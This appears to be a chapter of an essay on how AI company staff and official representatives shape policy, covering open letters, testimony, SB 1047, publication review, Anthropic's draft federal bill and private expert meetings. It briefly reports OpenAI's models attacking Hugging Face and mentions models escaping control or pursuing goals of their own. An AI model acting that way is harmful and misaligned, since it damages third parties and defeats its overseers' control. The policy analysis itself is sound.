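In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse the same uses. Their argument was the threshold model applied to companies. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

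The letter gained signatures quickly. An early count by The Decoder listed 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total at more than 450, of whom almost 400 worked at Google and about half gave their names. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group.

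More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, so they were asking a sympathetic executive to argue their case within the company.

The companies did not act together. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said respected both limits, though Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Google announced its classified contract in April. Staff at each company had learned from the letter what staff at the other thought, but the executives negotiating still had no assurance about what their rivals would do.

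Google staff had more success in 2018, when several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. Google could do this alone, whereas the 2026 signers wanted two competitors to hold out together while the government negotiated with both.

### Court briefs

When Anthropic went to court to challenge the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity. Fortune called this an unusual show of solidarity between employees of rival companies, whose chief executives were then criticising each other in public.

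They filed an amicus brief, a written argument from people who aren't parties to a case but want the judge to consider something, though the judge can ignore it. An amicus brief normally has to identify the people filing it and explain their interest, so they can rarely sign anonymously. That may partly explain why the brief had so many fewer signers than the letter, although organisers of a brief also need a lawyer and have to meet the court's deadlines.

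In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They opposed OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit parent's control. Unlike these twelve, the employees who filed in 2026 still had jobs to lose, but they were supporting a competitor against the government rather than directly opposing their own employers.

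### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Its signers wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

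*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list on the code-sharing site GitHub, showed 1,134 signatories that day, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Seventy of them left comments. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, the figure given in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). In October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) put the number of signatures from OpenAI at 394.

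| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated the percentages using slightly different counts of signers from the same evening. His calculations appear in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

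The signers included senior people from several AI companies. Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah signed. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, signed from OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao signed from Meta. Google DeepMind's signers included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was on the list by early August. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, was among the senior names at the top of the first day's list. TheZvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

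Anthropic and OpenAI quickly took positions. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and it hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so. TheZvi counts this as an endorsement, though the quoted statement supports the idea without mentioning the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also spoke the next day about the need to slow down.

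Several signers later resigned, including Coxon, Kirsch and Liguori. OpenAI also dismissed three signers, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, about two months after publication. No public evidence links those dismissals to the petition, and it would be odd for OpenAI to punish them for signing something that it had supported and hundreds of their colleagues had signed.

### One text, many opinions

The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said that building systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

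Others signed even though they did not think anyone should slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, warned that pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather governments planned it than improvised in a crisis, if they were going to attempt it anyway.

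Signers also disagreed about who should be in charge. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said his endorsement was conflicted because he did not trust governments with such powerful technology. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead, and Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

A few weren't sure what they were endorsing, or interpreted it in surprising ways. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people needed much more clarity about what deliberate pacing meant. Unlike most supporters of a slowdown, Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research without reducing the pace of research and development.

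### What the count proves

Trask's rough estimates imply that about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed on the first day. He took staff numbers from LinkedIn, where profiles can be out of date, and counted signers by searching the petition's website for company names, which might also have picked up mentions in comments. The Google figure is the hardest to interpret because he divided signers from across Google, including a Google Cloud security executive, by a staff number of about 10,000, far below Google's total.

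Even an accurate percentage of staff who signed would show only the minimum share willing to endorse the text, publicly or anonymously. If 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, the other 90 per cent may include people who opposed the text, never saw it, or agreed with it but dislike petitions. Nearly all of a company's staff can sign a letter, as OpenAI's did in 2023 to demand Altman's return, but OpenAI was much smaller then.

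The signers also chose themselves, and organisers may have chosen whom to ask. TheZvi thinks the effort concentrated on senior people, among whom the share of signers was well above 4 per cent. This makes the list more impressive as a statement by people who understand frontier models, but less useful as a guide to what ordinary staff think. However, the signers also include recruiters, sales staff and a lawyer, not only researchers.

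The wording attracted signatures partly because it committed people to little. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called it "notably careful and slightly vague". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told her they did not want a pause. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected to phrases such as "emerging risks". Readers might take that phrase to mean models that break out of test environments today, while signers might be thinking of machines that replace humanity.

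TheZvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends the ambiguity as necessary to get so many important people to sign. That compromise is reasonable if the aim is to persuade Washington to start preparing. But the number of signatures only measures support for the weakest reading that every signer could accept, roughly that governments should work out how to slow AI development in case they need to. A politician who cites the 1,324 employees as supporters of a slowdown would be overstating what they signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* states explicitly that the signers had not called for a stop or a pause. The organisers could have learned more by also offering a stronger statement and counting who signed it.

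A petition signed by a chief executive is also doubtful evidence of a separate staff view. An Anthropic employee who signed after Amodei did was agreeing with her boss and her employer's official position, so she took little risk and might even have felt some pressure to sign. Anthropic's higher share of signers may therefore reflect its leaders' approval as well as greater concern among its staff. A signature from Google or Meta is somewhat better evidence of an independent opinion, since neither company is reported to have endorsed the petition, though senior people at both had signed.

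The use of anonymity fits this explanation. Just under a quarter of the first day's signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, compared with about half for *We Will Not Be Divided* by Engadget's count and six of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories. The two earlier letters made demands of the signers' own employers, while *Pacing the Frontier* made its request to the government. Its argument that no company can slow down alone also gives executives a reason not to slow down in the meantime. The groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

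Still, the staff could have influenced the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been less willing to support the idea if hundreds of employees had not been about to do so anyway. Checking this would require knowing whether executives signed before or after most of their staff, but the public list doesn't give dates. Some comments clearly went beyond company policy. Swante Scholz, for example, wrote that he worried his employer, Google, was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

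### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The work on a joint letter usually ends once people have signed it, and nobody has to act if a company later breaks its promises. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to last longer. The group wants stronger safeguards and intends to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin, who had left OpenAI herself, encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

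The people she was addressing had already begun to organise. After the Hugging Face attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. Coxon's resignation led to more conversations in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and Meta staff also took part. Some employees urged their top executives to pause development. Others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private safety chats they belonged to. These details come from a dozen employees who spoke to the New York Times. Their accounts show that such networks exist at several companies, but not how many people belong to them.

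At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He may have been responding to employees' demands, Coxon's publicity, or both.

People can speak more frankly in private groups than in a public letter, but these groups are less private than members may assume. The Times quoted messages from an Anthropic chat within days. Conversations between staff at different companies are riskier still, because an engineer who explains why her company's latest model frightens her may be giving a competitor confidential information. The October dismissals at OpenAI, which followed an investigation into encrypted messages with an outsider, gave members of such chats good reason to be more careful.

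The Coalition's leverage depends on whether its members would act together when a company broke a commitment. They could, for example, refuse to work on a model until it had passed the promised tests. Refusing to work is far riskier than signing a petition and can't be done anonymously, so each member would need to see more colleagues join before taking part. If a pledge took effect only once enough colleagues had joined, no one would have to refuse alone. The Times did not report the Coalition's membership or any plan for such a pledge.

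## How representing a company changes what policymakers hear

*Pacing the Frontier* showed governments what more than a thousand employees were willing to sign, but the people who meet lawmakers on a company's behalf are mostly executives and policy staff. One of these representatives may fully share a worried researcher's opinion and still tell lawmakers something different, because she is speaking for her employer.

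### Four ways the message can change

A company normally settles its position before it sends anyone to a hearing. Its representative can explain that position, but she can't abandon it even if a senator makes a good point against it. The positions are well documented, but the instructions companies give their witnesses are private, so a claim that a particular witness would have said something else on her own is nearly always an inference.

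Lawyers and communications staff may also edit her words. The clearest example comes from government. In 1989, NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate subcommittee that the White House budget office had changed his written testimony to make his conclusions about global warming look less certain. No similar drafts from an AI company are public, so the claim that AI companies edit testimony is also an inference, although there is good evidence that companies edit research.

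Representatives also know that lawmakers may treat a casual remark as company policy. When the New York City Council questioned four AI companies on 5 October 2026, its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them about Sam Altman's comment, just made to Politico, that the world should accept some bad things happening for the sake of AI's benefits. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* describes this as one of the tenser moments. Such questioning very likely makes witnesses more guarded, though this is an inference.

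Finally, the company usually chooses whom to send. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta each sent policy staff, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The companies' reasons are not public, and policy staff do know more about legislation. But when someone asked OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, about the three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed four days earlier, she replied, perhaps truthfully, that she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information, so the council didn't learn from her why they were dismissed.

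### Publication review

A company can also remove a finding long before anyone drafts testimony. Many companies check staff research before allowing its release, a process known as publication review. Some review is necessary to catch errors and protect secrets, but it becomes a problem when reviewers also consider how a result will make the company look.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google told staff on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

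The report followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant research and didn't meet the company's standard for publication. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called breaches of its conduct and security rules. Google promised in early 2021 to change its review procedures. The paper came out anyway and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, which is unusual for research that a company tried to stop.

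Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar account of OpenAI, telling Fortune in August 2024 that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and took a scientific approach to risk, but it didn't address who reviews papers. Miles Brundage's complaint about OpenAI's publication limits is harder to dismiss as hostility, because he accepted some review and had helped write several versions of the rules.

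The dispute had spread to economics by 2025. In December, Wired cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI in September, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work that helped policymakers see both benefits and disruption.

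No one can count the papers that reviewers softened or that researchers never proposed. A company's witness can truthfully tell lawmakers that none of her employer's published studies show mass job losses, and the lawmakers cannot know whether anyone wrote an unpublished one that does.

### SB 1047

In late summer 2024, AI companies and their staff commented on the same bill within three weeks of each other. SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether the models could enable mass-casualty events or very damaging cyberattacks. It would also have protected whistleblowers at the developers and their contractors, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

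OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by Kwon. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological, nuclear and similar risks, that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Kwon supported the aim of safe development but gave no opinion on how likely the harms were. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, as Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans the bill required, but not to the plans' contents.

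On the same day, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter signed by Dario Amodei. Amendments had met many of the company's earlier objections, and Amodei now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time. The two official letters gave nearly opposite advice, and Amodei's shows that representing a company doesn't oblige someone to play down risk.

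Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable for developing AI.

William Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, replied to its letter two days later and accused it of fearmongering (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). Although they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had wanted, they contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had named specific problems, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial.

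Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then backed the bill in a joint statement on 9 September. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele. At least 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* takes that count from the San Francisco Standard. The word "rebel" therefore applies to a little under a third of the signers, and perhaps to some of the anonymous ones. It doesn't apply to Keele, because xAI's owner, Elon Musk, already supported the bill.

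| Signer | Stated risk | Confidence | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon, for OpenAI | Critical harms are a matter for federal agencies | No estimate | Drop the bill; regulate federally |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years | Benefits "likely" exceed costs; not certain | No outright request to sign; avoid overreach if it becomes law |
| Saunders and Kokotajlo | Foreseeable catastrophic harm if developers lack adequate precautions | No estimate | Pass the bill |
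| About 120 current and former staff | Severe risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | These "may soon" arise | Support for the bill |

The staff statement is no more alarming than Amodei's letter and is vaguer about timing, as one would expect of a text that 120 people had to accept. The staff differed from him mainly in supporting the bill without reservations.

The sharpest disagreement was over the provision that affected staff most directly. Amodei's letter listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among the problems lawmakers hadn't fixed. According to The Markup, Kokotajlo supported the bill partly because of those protections. An employer has a stake in how far the law lets its staff go in reporting on it. A legislator who consulted only the company friendliest to the bill would still have heard that the protections went too far.

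### What the letters achieved

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) credited the bill with drawing attention to the threats AI could pose. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. But he rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating the technology's implications for national security. OpenAI got the veto it wanted even though Newsom disagreed with its main argument.

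It is hard to credit Newsom's veto to OpenAI's letter, because Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and the US Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the bill. The staff statement evidently didn't persuade him. He signalled some discomfort with the bill on 17 September, eight days after the statement appeared, according to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024).

The evidence that policymakers noticed the Right to Warn letter is clearer. Two weeks after the letter came out, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a long quotation from it. So the committee's staff had read the letter and found it useful, though this doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's vote.

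According to the California State Senate, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models after the veto, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than SB 1047's and leave out contractors, which makes them closer to what Anthropic had wanted. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's letter led to the change, and other companies had the same interest in narrower protections.

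### Saunders and Altman in the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses included Mitchell, the researcher who had lost her job at Google. No company representative appeared, so the best comparison is with Altman, who had testified to the same subcommittee in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal made this comparison himself, recalling Altman's fear that AI could cause significant harm to the world and Altman's private assurances that safeguards would prevent it (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

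Altman had asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) asked for independent testing before and after release, an independent oversight body, a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for whistleblowers. Altman's proposal was at least as demanding, since an agency that grants licences can also refuse them.

The two men differed much more in what they said about OpenAI. Saunders told the senators that the company had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour. He also said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. An official witness is unlikely to volunteer that, and the senators could hardly have known to ask.

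Saunders was cautious in his forecasts. He called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, and gave no probability of catastrophe. He also warned that OpenAI's newest model showed the first steps towards a biological weapons risk. But he had left before its release and OpenAI had published that finding itself, so he was relying more on public information than on inside knowledge.

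Altman later dropped his request for licensing, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing models. Lawmakers who rely on official testimony need to check how old it is, because the company may give its next representative different instructions.

### The New York City Council hearing

The council heard both kinds of witness on the same day. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Their representatives testified under oath. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, sent nobody despite a subpoena. These details come from a CNBC report in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

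Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press report in KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). She concluded that none of the four could give a figure.

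Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a "reasonably high chance" that companies were building an AI adversary with goals of its own.

| Witness | Stated risk | Confidence | Request |
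|---|---|---|---|
| Dwyer, OpenAI | Catastrophe, at any of the levels she named, is unacceptable | Declined to estimate | Outside evaluators; openness to some of the council's ideas |
| Graham, Anthropic | Mistakes would have real consequences | No figure | "Smart regulation", with a role for states and cities |
| Friend, Google | National security concerns | No figure | A comprehensive federal framework |
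| Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Loss of control, possibly extinction | More likely than not | A slowdown in frontier development |
| Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | Dangers of a "move fast" culture | No figure reported | More transparency; slower development |

Graham's silence on numbers is the most revealing. He is a technical leader, so Anthropic had not avoided the question by sending a lobbyist. His colleague Evan Hubinger had published an estimate of more than 10 per cent four weeks earlier, and Wiblin notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Graham could have repeated either figure without revealing a secret. He may distrust such numbers, as many sensible people do, but it seems at least as likely that an estimate that is harmless in a colleague's post looks much more dangerous in sworn testimony on behalf of the company.

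The former employees were not a fair sample of staff opinion either. Menin, who had a package of bills to pass, asked Coxon to testify, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. One bill would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovered from an AI company. Coxon did not fully endorse her programme, since he thought one of its ideas, a "kill switch" for rogue systems, might help for a while but would not be enough.

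The industry witnesses therefore either represented a company or had left one, in Coxon's case with a public warning. Most employees who worry about AI fit neither description, but Menin invited current staff to come forward, on the record or confidentially. Some may find it easier to talk at private meetings under the Chatham House Rule.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Companies also send lawmakers draft legislation, often without telling the public. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own bill on frontier AI. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says Politico relied on three people who knew of the effort. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Copies of the text soon spread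 online.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

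Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators, paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers. In return, the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

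That last part surprised people who had followed Anthropic's lobbying. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company urged members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Whether the draft broke with this position depends on how strong it was.

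TheZvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes several critics of the draft bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, called it weaker than Anthropic's own policy framework from June. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from that summer. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the administration to use them responsibly. Anthropic had grounds for distrust, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

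Wiblin also complained that Anthropic had promoted the bill privately, in a way that made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object, and he urged its employees to speak up. Mowshowitz said he had published quickly so that those employees could look into the bill and ask questions.

Companies often share drafts privately. But if Bores was right, the important news was that the draft asked for less than the public June framework, and Anthropic employees who had seen only the framework couldn't have known that. It is not public how many employees saw the draft before Politico did, or whether any objected.

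Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in TheZvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said Anthropic had translated the public framework into a draft and shared that draft with a few offices because policymakers wanted to see the ideas as a bill. The draft left out some of what the company would like, such as the proposals in Amodei's September essay on slowing down, which were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Congress had therefore received a milder request in private than the one Amodei had made in public.

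Cimino also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California's law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also promised proposals on requirements for independent evaluators. Anthropic, he said, was still looking into stricter incident reporting and considering how to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

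According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but he blamed communication. Wiblin disagreed, because the promised changes still wouldn't let states halt a model themselves. Within days of the leak, outsiders got Anthropic to reconsider terms that its own staff might have questioned weeks before, which suggests that earlier publication might have led to changes sooner.

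### The case for official representation

Lawmakers still need to hear from people who speak for the company, because only an authorised representative can tell them what it will do. When Amodei wrote that SB 1047 imposed a "feasible compliance burden" on companies like his, the remark carried weight because he ran one of the companies that would have to comply. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted it in their own letter. They could say that the burden was manageable, but not on behalf of a company the bill would cover.

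Lawmakers can also hold a company to its official statements. Dwyer told the council that "we should not train models" unless there is an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Coxon told the same hearing that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. A council member could ask OpenAI for its case for the model it is training now, and the company couldn't reply that Dwyer had been speaking personally. An official statement binds a company less than a contract does, as Altman's change of mind about licensing shows, but the company at least has to explain why it changed its position.

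When a company has an official representative, legislators also don't have to work out who speaks for it. A senator who hears three OpenAI researchers give three opinions on a bill learns what those researchers think, but not whether the company will fight the bill in court. Researchers may also know only their own part of the business. An official position can combine what the security, legal and research teams know, if the people who write it listen to all of them.

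The accountability that makes official statements useful also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A researcher who posts a personal guess of 10 per cent probably creates no liability for her employer under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A witness who gives the same figure on the company's behalf might have to defend it to the attorney general, which is much harder than defending "I don't know".

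## Meetings, expert panels and surveys where staff take part as individuals

A regulator who can't get a risk estimate from a company's witness can look for one in meetings, expert panels and surveys where staff take part as individuals. Some organizers hide participants' identities, while others publish their names and ask everyone to ignore their employers, which is difficult.

### The Chatham House Rule

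The best-known rule for private meetings is the Chatham House Rule, published by the London foreign-policy institute of that name. Participants are "free to use the information received" but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of anyone else present. The Rule keeps a speaker's name and employer from people outside the meeting but doesn't hide them from the other participants, so an engineer who wants to criticise her company has reason to check the guest list first.

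The Chatham House Rule protects speakers' identities more than the information they share. If a staff member mentions an unpublished test result, an engineer from a rival company may use it, so long as he doesn't reveal who told him. She has still broken her confidentiality agreement, even if nobody repeats the remark. Some remarks also identify their source. If someone passes on an inside detail about the attack on Hugging Face, readers can guess that it came from OpenAI staff even if the company isn't mentioned.

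Organisers can choose stricter terms than the standard Chatham House Rule. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives a version that also forbids participants from saying they learned the information at that meeting, and Chatham House sometimes holds events off the record. The penalties are weak in either case. Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule* mentions exclusion from future meetings, which is a mild punishment if a disclosure leads to another person losing their job.

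The drawback of this protection is that outsiders can't ask the speaker for evidence or notice if she says the opposite in public the next day.

### Private diplomacy on the Pugwash model

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Participants attend in a private capacity and don't represent a government or institution. Pugwash has generally disclosed who attended but not who said what. So outsiders can learn where a participant works, but she has no authority to commit her employer to anything, and her employer can disown whatever she says.

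This let scientists try out ideas that their governments could later adopt. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that December offering to accept a few of them. The governments never agreed on inspections, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel, so their private opinions were usually close to their government's. American officials knew this, which gave them more reason to listen. Unofficial talks are often most useful when the participants are close to power, but such participants are also the hardest to believe when they say they speak only for themselves.

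The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva twice in 2023, at private meetings convened by the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation. Such talks let a company explore an agreement without proposing one, but the public learned of these meetings only when the newspaper reported them months later.

Smaller workshops publish the group's conclusions without saying who argued for what. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) came out of a two-day workshop on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Twenty people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking reached "general agreement" on two thresholds and four recommendations. Readers can't tell whether the industry participants accepted all four recommendations, because "general agreement" might mean unanimity or only a majority.

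### Individual membership at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no corporate members. People contribute as individuals, and anyone can join its mailing lists. The IETF holds no formal votes on standards. The chair of a working group decides whether it has reached "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the people in the room to hum. Contributors' names are public, and usually their employers are too, so they are accountable for what they say.

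The IETF's rules suggest that it expects employers may still influence people who take part as individuals. Ten volunteers, drawn at random, choose most of its leaders, and no more than two of the ten may share a main employer. Contributors must also disclose any patents they know of that cover their proposals, including their employer's.

A 2012 study of the IETF by the economist Timothy Simcoe supports this caution. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was, and compared proposed standards, which companies may have to build into their products, with documents that only provide information. Agreement on standards took longer to reach between 1993 and 2003, and he linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became a business. If engineers had set aside their employers' interests, the number of them who worked for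 companies should have mattered less. Commercial groups may also have taken on harder problems, but the comparison with informational documents makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

An earlier study by Simcoe and David Waguespack used a natural experiment to estimate how much authors' names matter. When the IETF received unusually many proposals, its announcement emails replaced some authors' names with "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack compared the effect of hiding a prominent author with that of hiding an obscure one, and estimated that visible names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between the two groups. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a screening. The study concerns personal reputation, but a famous employer's name probably influences engineers too.

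Neither study shows that a company told anyone what to say. An engineer may favour her employer's design because she helped build it and thinks it is good. Individual membership means her company can't formally direct her contribution or cast a vote through her, but her contribution can still reflect the company's interests.

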